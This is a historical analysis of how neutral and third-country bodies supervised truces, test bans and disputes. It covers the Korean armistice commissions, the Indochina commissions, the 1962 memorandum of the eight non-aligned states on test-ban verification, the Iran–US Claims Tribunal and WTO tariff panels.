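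India's position on the ninety days is good evidence of its independence. It thought the northern side deserved more time, but it voted against an extension because it believed that only the two commands together could grant one.

The last two votes were about the same paragraph. Sweden and Switzerland argued that the 120 days would run out on 22 January and the prisoners would then be civilians. The majority held that the explanations and the political conference, which had never met, had to come first.

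Either reading would have rewarded obstruction. If only the date mattered, the UNC's side could wait for it while the camp leaders kept men from the explanations. If the conference was essential, a government could keep 22,000 men in custody indefinitely by preventing it from meeting. The Swedish and Swiss reading seems to fit the text better, since the paragraph set a date and the Swedish member was probably right that it was meant to prevent endless custody. But the two commands had given the commission the right to interpret the text, and the Swedish and Swiss members accepted this even though they called the result wrong.

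Thimayya did not think he could keep the prisoners, release them or go on with the explanations. On 14 January he told both commands that he would return the men to the sides that had captured them, without changing their status. The UNC replied that it would take them but treat them as civilians from 23 January. Indian troops handed over 21,805 men on 20 and 21 January. The commission made its ruling on the 21st, and the UNC released the men on the 23rd.

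The northern side did not accept the commission's decisions either. It protested the end of the explanations and refused to take back the 347 men in the northern camp. The Indian guards gave up custody at midnight on 22 January with the prisoners still in the camp. On 28 January the North Korean and Chinese Red Cross societies took charge of them: 325 South Koreans, 21 Americans and one Briton.

Both commands also defeated the commission's attempt to try prisoners for murder. In the first case the accused asked for defence lawyers through the UNC, which supplied two Americans. The northern side objected and withheld the prosecution's witnesses, who had already gone home. A second trial, of three Koreans, began on 6 January. After the handover the UNC would not produce the defence witnesses, and the lawyers stopped coming. On 18 February Thimayya gave up seventeen suspects to the UNC under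 protest. The commission dissolved itself three days later, over the objections of Poland and Czechoslovakia.

### Three members in Vietnam

In July 1954 an international conference at Geneva ended France's war in Vietnam and divided the country into a communist North and an anti-communist South. The conference also created the International Commission for Supervision and Control. Clemson University's bibliography of the war describes the members as communist Poland, anti-communist Canada and neutral India, which supplied the chairman. Laos and Cambodia got similar commissions. Brendan Kelly writes that Canada's government found the invitation to serve "Unexpected, unwelcome, but unavoidable", in the collection by Lansdowne, Etheridge and Calvert, *Supervising a Peace That Never Was*.

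The negotiators had discussed what to do if the commission could not agree. An American delegate reported in a June 1954 telegram, since published by the U.S. State Department, that the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had suggested using the nine powers at the conference as a court of appeal. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, thought the idea worth studying. His Soviet counterpart, Molotov, said the nine might agree on collective measures. In the end, the powers that endorsed the conference's final declaration promised only to consult one another about anything the commission referred to them.

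The ceasefire agreement used two voting rules. Under Article 41 the commission adopted its recommendations by majority, so India and either of the other members could pass one. Article 42 required unanimity for violations that might restart the war, and named two kinds: an army's refusal to move to its own zone as planned, and an armed violation of the other side's zone, waters or airspace. One member could therefore block a decision on these charges, but if the three failed to agree, Article 43 required them to send a majority report and one or more minority reports to the conference powers. The Swiss had asked for much the same arrangement in Korea.

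Like the commission in Korea, the one in Vietnam had fixed teams at named points and mobile teams for other places, and it depended on the local authorities to let them work. By 1962 neither North nor South Vietnam was doing so properly. On 5 and 6 April the commission protested to Saigon and Hanoi that they were not cooperating with its attempts to look for war material, according to an editorial note by the State Department. In a question printed in Hansard (1962), a British member of parliament quoted a stronger complaint that the South had persistently denied the commission its right to inspect since December 1961.

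### The special report of June 1962

On 2 June 1962 the commission sent a special report to Britain and the Soviet Union, the co-chairmen of the Geneva conference. India and Canada formed the majority. Poland wrote a dissent, and India wrote a refutation of it.

Britain summarised the findings in a note to Moscow, which Hansard (1962) prints. The commission's majority had found it proved "beyond reasonable doubt" that North Vietnam's army had broken four articles of the ceasefire in specific instances. The North had sent people, arms and supplies into the South to support attacks on its government, and had let others use northern territory to encourage them. The commission also found that the South had broken the agreement by accepting increased American military aid.

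An international body named both sides as violators, and its members explained their disagreement in writing, which the supervisory commission in Korea had never managed to do. Readers could compare the majority's case with Poland's and see that India, which belonged to neither camp, had accepted the case against the North.

Britain's reaction was less impressive. In its note, Britain pointed out that a report covering the period from February 1959 had already mentioned complaints of northern subversion, while the increase in American aid began only in December 1961. It concluded that the North was the root cause of the trouble. But recording a complaint does not establish that it is true, and even a good reason for the American aid would not have made it lawful under the agreement.

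The Soviet reply of 2 July, also in Hansard (1962), was just as selective. Moscow accepted only the parts of the report that all three members had supported, and otherwise endorsed Poland's dissent. It pointed out that Britain had not mentioned a finding that the South had, in effect, a military alliance with the United States, which the agreement forbade. It then blamed the whole war on the Americans and demanded that they leave.

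Britain had proposed that the co-chairmen ask the commission to deal faster with southern complaints, consider posting mobile teams on Vietnam's borders, and give priority to stopping further northern violations. It also wanted them to urge both halves of the country to cooperate with the inspectors again. By 23 July Edward Heath, a British minister, was telling parliament that the Soviet government had not responded to the appeal for cooperation. He also ruled out recalling the Geneva conference. The commission could decide by two votes to one, but the co-chairmen above it could act jointly only if both agreed. The Geneva negotiators had removed the even split between the two sides from the commission but kept it one level up, much as in Korea, where an evenly divided Military Armistice Commission stood above the inspectors.

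The report still had some effect outside the commission. According to the U.S. State Department's *Final Report of the Vietnam Task Force*, American diplomats used it to draw the world's attention to the North's attack on the South. A majority finding helped them because they could quote India as well as an ally. The report did not persuade the Soviet Union or slow the war.

The commission stayed in Vietnam for another decade. The Government of Canada's *International Commission for Supervision and Control* records that Canada's military contingent fell from 82 people in July 1955 to about 20 at the start of 1970. Two Canadian soldiers died in October 1965 when their aircraft was lost on the way to Hanoi.

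### Four members and unanimity in 1973

The Paris agreement of 27 January 1973 ended direct American involvement in the war and set up the International Commission of Control and Supervision. Its members were Canada, Indonesia, Hungary and Poland. Two were communist and two anti-communist, so the negotiators had returned to the even split used in Korea. According to the Government of Canada's *Operation GALLANT*, the four signatories were to settle disputes through a separate Joint Military Commission. The signatories were the United States, North Vietnam, South Vietnam and the communist Provisional Revolutionary Government in the South.

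Article 18 of the 1973 agreement required the new commission to work by "consultations and unanimity", and a protocol applied this rule to its reports. If the members disagreed, the commission could pass on their different views to the parties, but these did not count as reports of the commission. If Canadian and Indonesian officers had seen northern tanks arriving after the ceasefire, and the Hungarians and Poles would not confirm it, the first two could have described the tanks, but their account would have had about the same standing as the "informational" reports of single members in Korea. Under the 1973 rule, Poland alone could have blocked the finding that India and Canada made over its objection in 1962.

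The earlier problems with access also recurred. Valour Canada's *Vietnam Ceasefire Enforcement* reports that the 290 Canadians had no way to enforce the ceasefire. One officer joked that he had spent eight weeks of his six months in a traffic jam and another six weeks trying to complete a telephone call.

Canada had joined on the condition that it could withdraw if the commission turned out badly. On 30 May 1973 its foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, announced that it was leaving. In Reuters' *Canadian External Affairs Minister Mitchell Sharp Announces Canada's Withdrawal* (1973), he explained that a peace observation team could hope to succeed only if both parties had entered into the settlement genuinely. He blamed the parties more than the voting rule. By then Canada had spent nineteen years reporting on truces in Indochina that the parties did not keep, and it had little reason to continue.

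The Canadians left in July and Iran took their place, which kept the two-against-two balance. Canada's exit clause, which Sweden and Switzerland had lacked in Korea, allowed it to end its association with a truce that nobody was keeping. The clause did not give the parties any more reason to keep the truce, and the war continued until northern forces took Saigon in April 1975.

*Between Frustration and Success* (Turcotte and MacFarlane, 2025) calls the commission a partial success, mainly because of the help Canada gave its American ally. Helping an ally is an odd standard for judging a neutral supervisor, though a realistic one for a member chosen to balance two communist states. The study also notes that the commission supervised prisoner exchanges.

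### Votes, access and the will to keep a truce

The parties' willingness to carry out a decision explains more of the outcomes of these exchanges than the voting rule for reaching one. The 1973 commission required unanimity, the strictest rule of the three, but this was no great obstacle because the United States wanted its prisoners home and North Vietnam wanted the Americans out. The Korean prisoner commission had the easiest rule and far greater powers, but its ruling of January 1954 did not keep any prisoners in custody.

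The effect of access is clearest in the Korean prisoner commission, because the same voting rule applied in both of its camps. In the northern camp, the explanations began on 2 December and went smoothly while the prisoners cooperated, but broke down on 11 December, when the prisoners started asking long questions of their own and then refused to come out. In the southern camp, the leaders had controlled who came out from the start. The commission could not make up for this lack of access by voting unless its members were also prepared to use force. Similarly, a majority in Vietnam could protest that Saigon had closed a port to inspectors, but could not reopen the port.

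Having a member who could break ties mainly changed what a commission could put on record. The four states that had split evenly over the prisoner camps in October 1953 also sat with India on the prisoner commission, which produced a majority report two months later. In Vietnam, two members could charge the North with violations in 1962, but after the return to an even number of members and a unanimity rule, no two members could speak for the commission. These comparisons are rough because the wars, tasks and people were different, but they support the same conclusion, and the mechanism is simple and plausible.

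A formal record is useful if other governments trust the member that cast the deciding vote. India's vote was credible in 1962 because India was allied with neither side. The Soviet Union could still dismiss the finding by treating Poland's dissent as the true account, and publishing the dissent alongside the finding made this easier. The alternative in 1973 was no finding at all, which suited a violator better.

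The arrangement also put great pressure on India. In Korea the northern side accused Thimayya of giving in to "secret agents", the UNC accused the commission of assuming that prisoners wanted to go home, and South Korea's government threatened it. India supplied the soldiers as well as the deciding vote, so it had to weigh each ruling against what its own troops would have to do next. A country with the deciding vote but no troops in the camp might have authorised force on 16 October, though it is not clear that this would have been better.

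## Neutral states and the nuclear test ban

Inspectors in Korea and Vietnam could see a shipment only if they were at the right port or station. A nuclear test is harder to hide, because seismographs thousands of kilometres away can record even an underground explosion. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a test ban in 1958, they therefore needed outsiders to judge whether a given tremor was an earthquake or a bomb, which was a narrower job than watching a frontier.

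Whether a tremor was an earthquake or an explosion is a factual question, so neutrals should be well suited to answering it. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, while an explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. Seismologists can usually tell large ones apart, but around 1960 they often could not distinguish small ones recorded far away. The American and British governments concluded that inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet government regarded such visits as spying.

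### A council of three

By early 1961 the three governments had agreed that a single neutral administrator would run the control organisation. On 21 March the Soviet delegation withdrew its consent. John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, described its new proposal in a memorandum reproduced in the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation*. The administrator would be replaced by a council of three, with one member each for the Soviet Union, the Western powers and the uncommitted countries, which could act only if all three agreed.

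The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave his reason to the American journalist Walter Lippmann in April. *Hopes Fade At Geneva* (1961), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, quotes his view that there were neutral countries but "no neutral men". Time's *The Three Horses* traces this view to the Congo crisis of 1960, when Khrushchev believed that the UN Secretary-General, the Swede Dag Hammarskjöld, had worked against Soviet interests. Khrushchev wanted three secretaries to run the United Nations as well. People called the scheme the troika, after the Russian carriage drawn by three horses.

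Khrushchev's objection had some merit, since an administrator would decide which inspectors to send and when, and a citizen of a neutral country may still prefer one side. But his remedy would have made the neutral member almost useless, because the Soviet Union could have vetoed anything the neutral and Western members agreed on, much as under the Korean parity rule. On the Korean prisoner commission, by contrast, India could form a majority with either pair of members.

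McCloy thought the council would nullify independent inspection and set a precedent for every later disarmament agreement. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, preferred to answer that the Soviet Union already had enough protection. His *Supnu 1428 from Geneva, March 24* cited the West's offer of equal numbers for the two sides on the commission that would supervise the administrator. Under this "4–4–3 formula", each side would have four members and other countries would have three. The West alone could not have outvoted the Soviet Union, but it could have done so with the help of the other three members, and someone who believed there were no neutral men would have expected them to help.

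Dean could only guess at the Soviet motive. Moscow may have wanted the Americans to walk out and take the blame, or it may have been playing for time. In June, Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna and came home convinced that the Soviet Union had lost interest in a ban. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told congressional leaders that the question now was how to break off the talks so that the Soviets would seem responsible.

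The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In November the Soviet government proposed a draft agreement that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, with no international inspectors. Each country would monitor the others by *national technical means* (its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence). The parties would not test underground until they had agreed on a control system as part of general disarmament.

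### The memorandum of the eight

A new disarmament conference opened in Geneva in March 1962 and formed a subcommittee of the three nuclear powers to discuss tests. Poland and Czechoslovakia, which had counted as neutral in Korea, attended the conference as Soviet allies. Eight other members belonged to neither camp: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt).

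On 16 April the eight put forward a joint memorandum of about a page and a half. *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference* (Zorin and Dean, 1962) includes its text. The memorandum proposed control "on a purely scientific and non-political basis". Observation posts, mostly existing national ones, would send their data to an International Commission of a few highly qualified scientists, "possibly from non-aligned countries". The scientists would examine the data and report any explosion or suspicious event.

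If the scientists could not identify an event, they would tell the country where it had happened which points needed clearing up. The scientists and that country would then consult on what else might help, including a visit to the site. The scientists would then send their assessment to all the parties, each of which could decide for itself what to do about the treaty.

Under the memorandum, the scientists would do the verification, and no joint body would rule on whether a violation had occurred. A government that believed the other side had tested a bomb could leave the treaty without anyone's permission. This avoided one weakness of the Korean armistice, which required ten officers from the two armies to agree that there had been a violation.

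The Soviet government offered on 19 April to treat the memorandum as a basis for negotiation. It argued that national systems had recorded every nuclear explosion so far, including a recent Soviet underground test that the Americans had detected from abroad. This evidence was weaker than it sounded, because foreign governments could not have counted a test that their instruments had missed. The United States and Britain also accepted the memorandum, but only as "one of the bases" for negotiation.

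### Could the scientists insist on a visit?

Neither side could say exactly what it had accepted. The memorandum said that all parties should accept an obligation to give the commission the facts it needed, and that "pursuant to this obligation the parties to the treaty could invite the Commission" to visit. The Soviet Union stressed that visits were by invitation, while the United States stressed the obligation.

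The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, set out his reading on 3 May, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twelfth Meeting* (1962). Dean went through the text clause by clause on 20 July, in the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-First Meeting* (1962).

| Wording of the memorandum | Soviet reading | American reading |
|---|---|---|
| A system "based and built upon" national networks, with new posts "if necessary" | National posts replace the international network the West wanted | The system is international, even if countries run some of its posts |
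| Parties "could invite" the commission | Inspectors come only if the country asks them | Inviting them is how a country meets its duty to supply facts |
| Consultation on further measures, "including verification in loco" | This refers back to the invitation | The commission decides what needs clarifying, and the country must cooperate |

The wording on visits favours the Soviet reading. "Could invite" is an odd way to express a duty when the eight could easily have written "shall invite". But the Soviet reading gives too little weight to the obligation to supply facts. If only a visit could establish what had happened, a government that refused one would be withholding the facts it had promised.

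The text makes most sense as a compromise. A country could keep the inspectors out, but the commission would then report that it could not identify the event, and the other parties could draw their own conclusions. By Tsarapkin's account, Dean called inspection by invitation "entirely meaningless". That was too strong, because the other parties would have learned something from a refusal, though not enough. A government with no bomb to hide might still have refused because it had a missile base near the site, just as the base commander at Uiju might have had innocent reasons for withholding his flight log.

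The eight sponsors could have settled what their memorandum meant, and Dean remarked in July that none of them had told him his interpretation was wrong. Two months earlier, his delegation had explained their silence to Washington in a confidential message, the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*. The delegation wrote that American efforts to keep attention on whose interpretation was correct had "deterred" the sponsors from entering a direct East–West quarrel over the document. It had also taken care not to give up any of the existing American position while appearing to explore the memorandum seriously.

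The Soviet side helped the tactic by refusing to discuss other details, such as the make-up of the commission, until the Americans accepted inspection by invitation. The eight neutral states were reluctant to offend either side, so they gave no authoritative answer.

### Who would sit on the commission

Dean observed that the memorandum did not specify the commission's size, its voting procedure, its standard of proof, or whether the scientists would represent their governments. An Ethiopian delegate had already told the conference that the document was "not a blueprint for a treaty".

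Dean wanted the commission to have outstanding scientists who would also represent governments, and seats for the nuclear powers. He thought some questions would be too politically important to leave to scientists with no link to the parties. The British minister Joseph Godber also wanted government representatives, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Tenth Meeting* (1962). The Western governments had rejected Khrushchev's claim that no man was neutral, but they too were unwilling to rely on neutral scientists alone. They differed from him mainly over the veto, since Dean insisted that no single member should be able to stop an inspection.

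The memorandum brought the sides closer. A speaker in a United Nations committee later said that it had "certainly unfrozen the situation". The Soviet Union now accepted an international commission that could visit Soviet territory by invitation. The Western powers accepted that the system could use national stations and would need substantially fewer inspections than they had thought.

The West changed its position partly because instruments had improved. Dean reported in July that seismometers in abandoned oil wells, at depths of nearly 3,000 metres, were five to ten times as sensitive as those on the surface. He added that these preliminary findings did not remove the need to visit the site of an unidentified tremor.

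### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The argument about neutral scientists gave way to haggling over the number of visits. The Western draft before the conference in April 1962 called for twelve to twenty a year, and the Soviet draft for none. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reports that the Soviet Union agreed to three in January 1963, and that the United States came down to seven from between ten and twelve. In April 1963, according to a press report of the time, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, the American and British ambassadors offered to spread a fixed number of visits, believed to be thirty, over seven years. This was slightly more than four a year, but Khrushchev had just hinted that he might withdraw even his existing offer.

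The difference between three and seven inspections a year mattered to anyone worried about a series of secret tests. If a country had 100 unexplained tremors in a year and ten of them were bombs, inspectors who visited seven at random would have a 53 per cent chance of reaching at least one bomb site. With three visits, the chance would be 27 per cent. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, though they might still find no proof at a bomb site. Each extra visit also meant another group of foreigners looking around Soviet territory, and Khrushchev had called such inspections a demand for "complete reconnaissance of the Soviet Union".

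The three powers avoided the inspection problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty they signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Aircraft could collect radioactive debris from an atmospheric test without entering the other side's airspace, and other sensors could monitor the sea and space, so national technical means were sufficient and no party had to admit inspectors. Underground tests remained lawful as long as they did not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

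The treaty's ban was close to the Soviet draft of November 1961, except that the draft would also have halted underground tests until the parties agreed on controls. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which was the main public worry. But it had no commission of scientists and no role for neutral states, and the nuclear powers went on testing underground for decades.

### Six countries offer to monitor a halt

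In 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania formed a group to press for an end to the nuclear arms race. The Los Angeles Times' *Group Will Urge End of Nuclear Arms Race* reports that they first met in New Delhi in January 1985. India, Mexico and Sweden had sponsored the 1962 memorandum. The group was not strictly neutral, since Greece belonged to NATO.

The six asked the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend testing and offered to help check that they had done so. In a message to the two leaders, Alfonsín, de la Madrid and colleagues wrote that third-party verification would give a high degree of certainty that test programmes had stopped. They intended to set up monitoring on their own territories, so neither superpower would have had to admit anyone. At a summit in Ixtapa, Mexico, on 7 August 1986, they adopted a separate document on verification,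 which is listed in the United Nations' *Letter dated 86/08/13 addressed to the President of the Conference on Disarmament* (1986).

The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, but President Reagan's government would not join him, arguing that the United States had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack. The six were therefore offering to solve the problem of monitoring when it was no longer the main obstacle. Even perfect monitoring would not have persuaded a government that wanted to test. NZPA-Reuter's *Disarmament call* reported that in January 1988 the group proposed that the United Nations should monitor a ban instead.

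American and Soviet scientists did some of the monitoring themselves. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. That summer American seismologists began installing instruments in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the main Soviet test site. The agreement also provided for stations near the American test site in Nevada.

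The project showed that the Soviet government would admit American scientists and their instruments to a region it had guarded closely. The stations also recorded how seismic waves travelled through the local rock, which helped researchers estimate how small an explosion they could detect. But the stations did not verify a ban, and when the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during the explosions.

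### Shared data and national judgement

In 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference set up a group of seismologists at Sweden's suggestion. Over the next two decades they designed and tested a worldwide exchange of seismic data. Their work contributed to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones.

The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and sixteen laboratories around the world. Seismographs detect vibrations in the ground, underwater microphones pick up sound in the oceans, and other sensors detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Filters collect radioactive particles and gases. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, where analysts locate events and compare them with the usual characteristics of earthquakes and explosions. All member states can see the raw data and the analysis.

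The treaty leaves member states, not the centre, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. This is more cautious than the 1962 memorandum, under which scientists were to send the parties an assessment of each suspicious event. The treaty's arrangement protects analysts from having to accuse a government that pays for their work or has stations on its territory. No state can suppress the data by voting against a finding, but states that want an authoritative finding cannot get one from the centre in Vienna.

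The treaty is much stricter than the memorandum about visits, however. Once it is in force, any member can request an inspection and can cite its own intelligence as well as the shared data. The inspection goes ahead if at least 30 members of a 51-member executive council approve. The country under suspicion cannot veto it, which is the rule Dean wanted in 1962.

Shared instruments have largely ended disputes about big explosions. Nobody seriously doubts that North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, though it also announced them. Small events are still disputed. In February 2026 an American official told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", or setting off a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the tremor. China denied the charge.

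Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, said that the network had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart that day. Both were far below the size the network was designed to identify as nuclear tests, and he said the data alone could not show what had caused them. Another American official maintained that the record from a station in Kazakhstan pointed to an explosion.

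The 2026 dispute was over how to interpret the evidence. Both governments could examine the same seismic record, whereas at Uiju in 1953 the inspectors never saw the log that might have dated the jets. This is progress, because outside seismologists can test the American claim against the seismic record. But they cannot test any secret intelligence behind the claim, and a tremor this small may not provide enough information to settle the question, even for an impartial analyst.

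Governments can also disagree about what the treaty forbids, because it bans any nuclear explosion without defining the term. The United States interprets this as a ban on any experiment that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, and it has questioned whether Russia and China keep to that standard. Governments cannot use seismic data to settle what "explosion" means, just as inspectors in Korea could not decide what counted as an aircraft of "the same type".

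A visit to the Chinese test site might have helped, at least soon after the event. But the treaty is not in force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it, so nobody can demand an inspection. China could still invite one. The Soviet Union thought the eight neutral states had proposed only this kind of inspection by invitation in 1962.

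## Third-country judges between the United States and Iran, and between the United States and China

The experts who run the test-ban network supply data and leave governments to judge one another. In disputes over unpaid debts and tariffs, however, the United States has let citizens of third countries decide who was right. A tribunal in The Hague has ruled on claims between the United States and Iran since the 1980s, and panels of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have ruled on complaints between the United States and China. Both can rule even when the losing side objects, which neither the supervisory commission in Korea nor the Military Armistice Commission above it could do.

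### A tribunal to end the hostage crisis

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and the United States froze Iran's assets. Algeria mediated, and on 19 January 1981 it recorded what each government had agreed to do. Iran would free its 52 hostages, and the United States would release the assets and end all lawsuits against Iran in American courts. Many of those lawsuits came from companies that had lost property or contracts in the revolution, so the two governments set up the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal to hear their claims instead.

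Under the Government of Algeria's *Claims Settlement Declaration* (1981), the tribunal has nine members. The United States and Iran each appoint three, and these six choose three more from third countries. Most cases go to a chamber with one American, one Iranian and one third-country member, who presides.

Neither Iran nor the United States can keep a third-country seat on the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal empty by rejecting every candidate. Under the *Tribunal Rules of Procedure* (1983), if the members cannot agree on a candidate, an outside "appointing authority" sends both sides the same list of at least three names. Each side deletes the names it objects to and ranks the rest. If Iran deletes two names out of five and the United States deletes two others, the fifth person gets the seat. If no name remains, the authority can choose someone else.

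Every award needs a majority, so a chairman needs the vote of at least one of the two nominated members. Suppose an American company claims $10 million, the chairman thinks it deserves $4 million and the Iranian member would give it nothing. The American member can hold out for more and risk getting no award, or settle for $4 million. Howard Holtzmann, one of the American members, faced this kind of choice in 1983 and voted for an award he considered inadequate, writing that something was better than nothing. The Polish and Czechoslovak members of Korea's prisoner commission had reasoned similarly when they voted for India's report.

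The rules also make it hard to stop a case by refusing to take part. If one of three arbitrators will not sign an award, the others state the reason and issue it anyway. If a party stays away from a hearing without good cause, the tribunal can proceed. If a party withholds documents, the tribunal can decide on the evidence it has. A rule like this would have helped at Uiju in 1953, where the base commander withheld his flight log. But it would not have supplied the missing evidence, and the UNC would still have had to prove its charge.

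### The account that paid the awards

A company that won an award against Iran could be paid from a security account without waiting for Iran to pay. The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) required half of the Iranian money coming back from banks in the United States to go to Iran and half to go into this account, until the account held $1 billion. Iran had to add money whenever the balance fell below $500 million. It will get back whatever remains once the tribunal's president certifies that all awards against it have been satisfied.

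Iran later let the balance stay below the minimum, and in 2000 the tribunal found that it had broken this obligation. By then most of the private claimants had been paid. The United States made no similar deposit, but Iran could ask any country's courts to enforce an award that the United States had not paid.

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal reports that claimants filed about 1,000 claims of $250,000 or more and about 2,800 smaller ones. The U.S. Department of State gives a higher figure, about 4,700 private American claims, and reports that almost all have ended and that Americans won more than $2.5 billion.

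The two governments settled most of the small claims for a lump sum in May 1990, so the tribunal did not have to hear them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Completed Programs* lists 3,066 claims under this settlement, of which 1,066 succeeded. The successful claimants received all of their principal and about 35 per cent of the interest.

### The assault on a Swedish judge

Iran began attacking the third-country members almost at once. In January 1982 it declared that Nils Mangård, a Swedish judge, was not neutral and could no longer serve. The central question in the reports of the dispute, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Re Judge N. Mangård* (1982) and the Appointing Authority's *Re Judge N. Mangård* (1982), was whether a government could disqualify an arbitrator by its own declaration. Mangård kept his seat. North Korea did much the same to Poland in 1994, but no outside authority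 existed to overrule it.

In August 1983 an Iranian member, Shafei Shafeiei, wrote two memos explaining why he had not signed several awards, which stood without his signature. The other members of his chamber had continued working in July while he was absent. In a statement with the memos attached, Shafeiei (1983) accused them, including a former chief justice of France's supreme court, of lies and hypocrisy and said he was "condemned to work" with them.

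On 3 September 1984 Shafeiei and another Iranian member, Mahmoud Kashani, physically attacked Mangård at the tribunal. The president suspended proceedings, and the United States asked the appointing authority to remove both men. Iran replaced them before the authority ruled, and proceedings resumed within months.

The nominated members often favoured their own side, and after 1984 nobody could have thought that all of them were impartial. The tribunal survived because it did not depend on their impartiality. Under the parity rule in Korea, members could block a decision by staying away. But if an Iranian member stayed away from his chamber, the American member and the chairman could decide without him, and the security account would still pay the winner. Iran therefore did better by sending replacements who would argue its case, and it also had claims of its own to pursue.

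### When the United States lost

In 2014 the tribunal ordered the United States to pay Iran $842,468.14 in legal costs. The United States had promised in 1981 to end the lawsuits against Iran, but the American Society of International Law reports that Iran still had to defend itself in American courts.

A larger award followed in 2020, when the tribunal ordered the United States to pay about $29 million and return some Iranian property, including a Stradivarius violin. Smyth (2026), in *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip*, found it unclear whether the United States had complied. According to *US Deposits $43 Million Compensation in Iran's Account*, which cites Iran's state news agency, the United States has paid $43 million, apparently under the same award. The difference is probably interest. Iranian officials had little reason to report a payment the United States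 had not made, although they may have wanted to advertise a victory.

The United States has also settled before a ruling. Before the revolution, Iran's government had paid into a trust account for American weapons, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* describes the long case that followed. In 2016 the United States agreed to return $400 million with interest. It delivered the $400 million in cash at almost the same time as Iran released five American prisoners. Republicans called it a ransom, as Smyth recounts, so a government may face political criticism at home even for settling a debt it accepts.

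Iran's remaining claims mostly concern military equipment it bought before 1979, and Smyth reports that the claims may be worth tens of billions of dollars. The tribunal held hearings on the largest in 2019 and was still deliberating in February 2026.

### The ruling of September 2020 on American tariffs

A WTO panel normally has three members, proposed by the WTO's staff rather than nominated by each side. Citizens of the countries in dispute cannot serve unless both sides agree. If the two governments have not agreed on a panel within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's director-general to appoint one.

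In 2018 the United States put extra duties on Chinese goods worth about $34 billion a year, and then on another $200 billion's worth, accusing China of stealing American technology or forcing companies to hand it over. China complained to the WTO, and a WTO panel issued its report, *United States — Tariff Measures on Certain Goods from China* (2020), on 15 September 2020. *WTO Panel Rules Against U.S. Claim that Tariffs on Chinese Goods* (2021) explains that the panel found the duties broke two basic rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). One rule requires a member to treat every other member's goods alike, and the other caps the duty it may charge.

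One of the United States' two defences, made in its first submission (USTR, *United States*, 2019), was that both countries understood the matter was "not a WTO issue", since they were dealing with it through talks and tariffs of their own. The panel rejected the claim that the two had reached a settlement, as ASIL notes. That claim was hard to sustain while China was still pressing its complaint.

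The United States' other defence was that the duties were "necessary to protect public morals", an exception GATT allows. The panel asked whether the policy had a public-morals objective, whether the United States had designed the duties to serve that objective, and whether they were necessary for it. It accepted that a country's objections to theft and unfair competition could concern its public morals. But it found that the United States had not shown how taxing the goods on its lists protected those morals, or why it needed to go so far.

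The American trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, answered that the panel had not disputed his evidence of Chinese misconduct and that its decision showed the WTO had no remedy for it. *WTO Panel Decision in United States* (Stewart, 2020) reprints the press release and also treats the ruling as a reason for comprehensive reform. Lighthizer had a point about the gap in the rules, since some of the conduct he described may not have broken any WTO agreement, but that did not make his tariffs lawful. The United States kept the duties and appealed in October.

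### The ruling of August 2023 on Chinese tariffs

The next case began in 2018, when the United States imposed duties of 25 per cent on imported steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security. China responded with duties on about $3 billion of American goods, and the United States filed a complaint.

China said it was entitled to respond because the steel and aluminium tariffs were really "safeguards", whatever the United States called them. WTO rules let a country impose these temporary duties to protect an industry from a sudden surge of imports, and they let exporting countries hurt by the duties withdraw trade benefits of similar value.

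In the WTO's *China* (2023), the panel disagreed. It found that the rules on safeguards did not apply because the United States had adopted the tariffs under GATT's security exception, so China had no right to rebalance under those rules. According to WTTL's *WTO Win for US in Steel Spat with China*, the panel found that China's duties broke the same two GATT articles that the United States had broken in the 2020 case.

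The ruling did not approve the American tariffs. In December 2022 another panel, in a case brought by China, had found that the security exception did not justify them. Both countries had therefore broken the rules. China's mistake was to retaliate without first getting a ruling and then the WTO's permission. The UNC had similarly suspended inspections in Korea on its own judgement that the other side had cheated.

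Each government emphasized the part of the panel's report that it liked. The South China Morning Post's *WTO finds China acted ‘inconsistently’ by imposing additional duties* reports that China demanded an immediate end to the American tariffs, while American officials welcomed the finding against China's "sham" safeguard claim. The American officials did not mention removing the tariffs that had started the dispute. China appealed in September, five years after the first American request for talks. Bahamas Trade Info's notice *China appeals WTO dispute panel report regarding Chinese duties on US products* (2023) gives 20 September as the date the WTO circulated the appeal.

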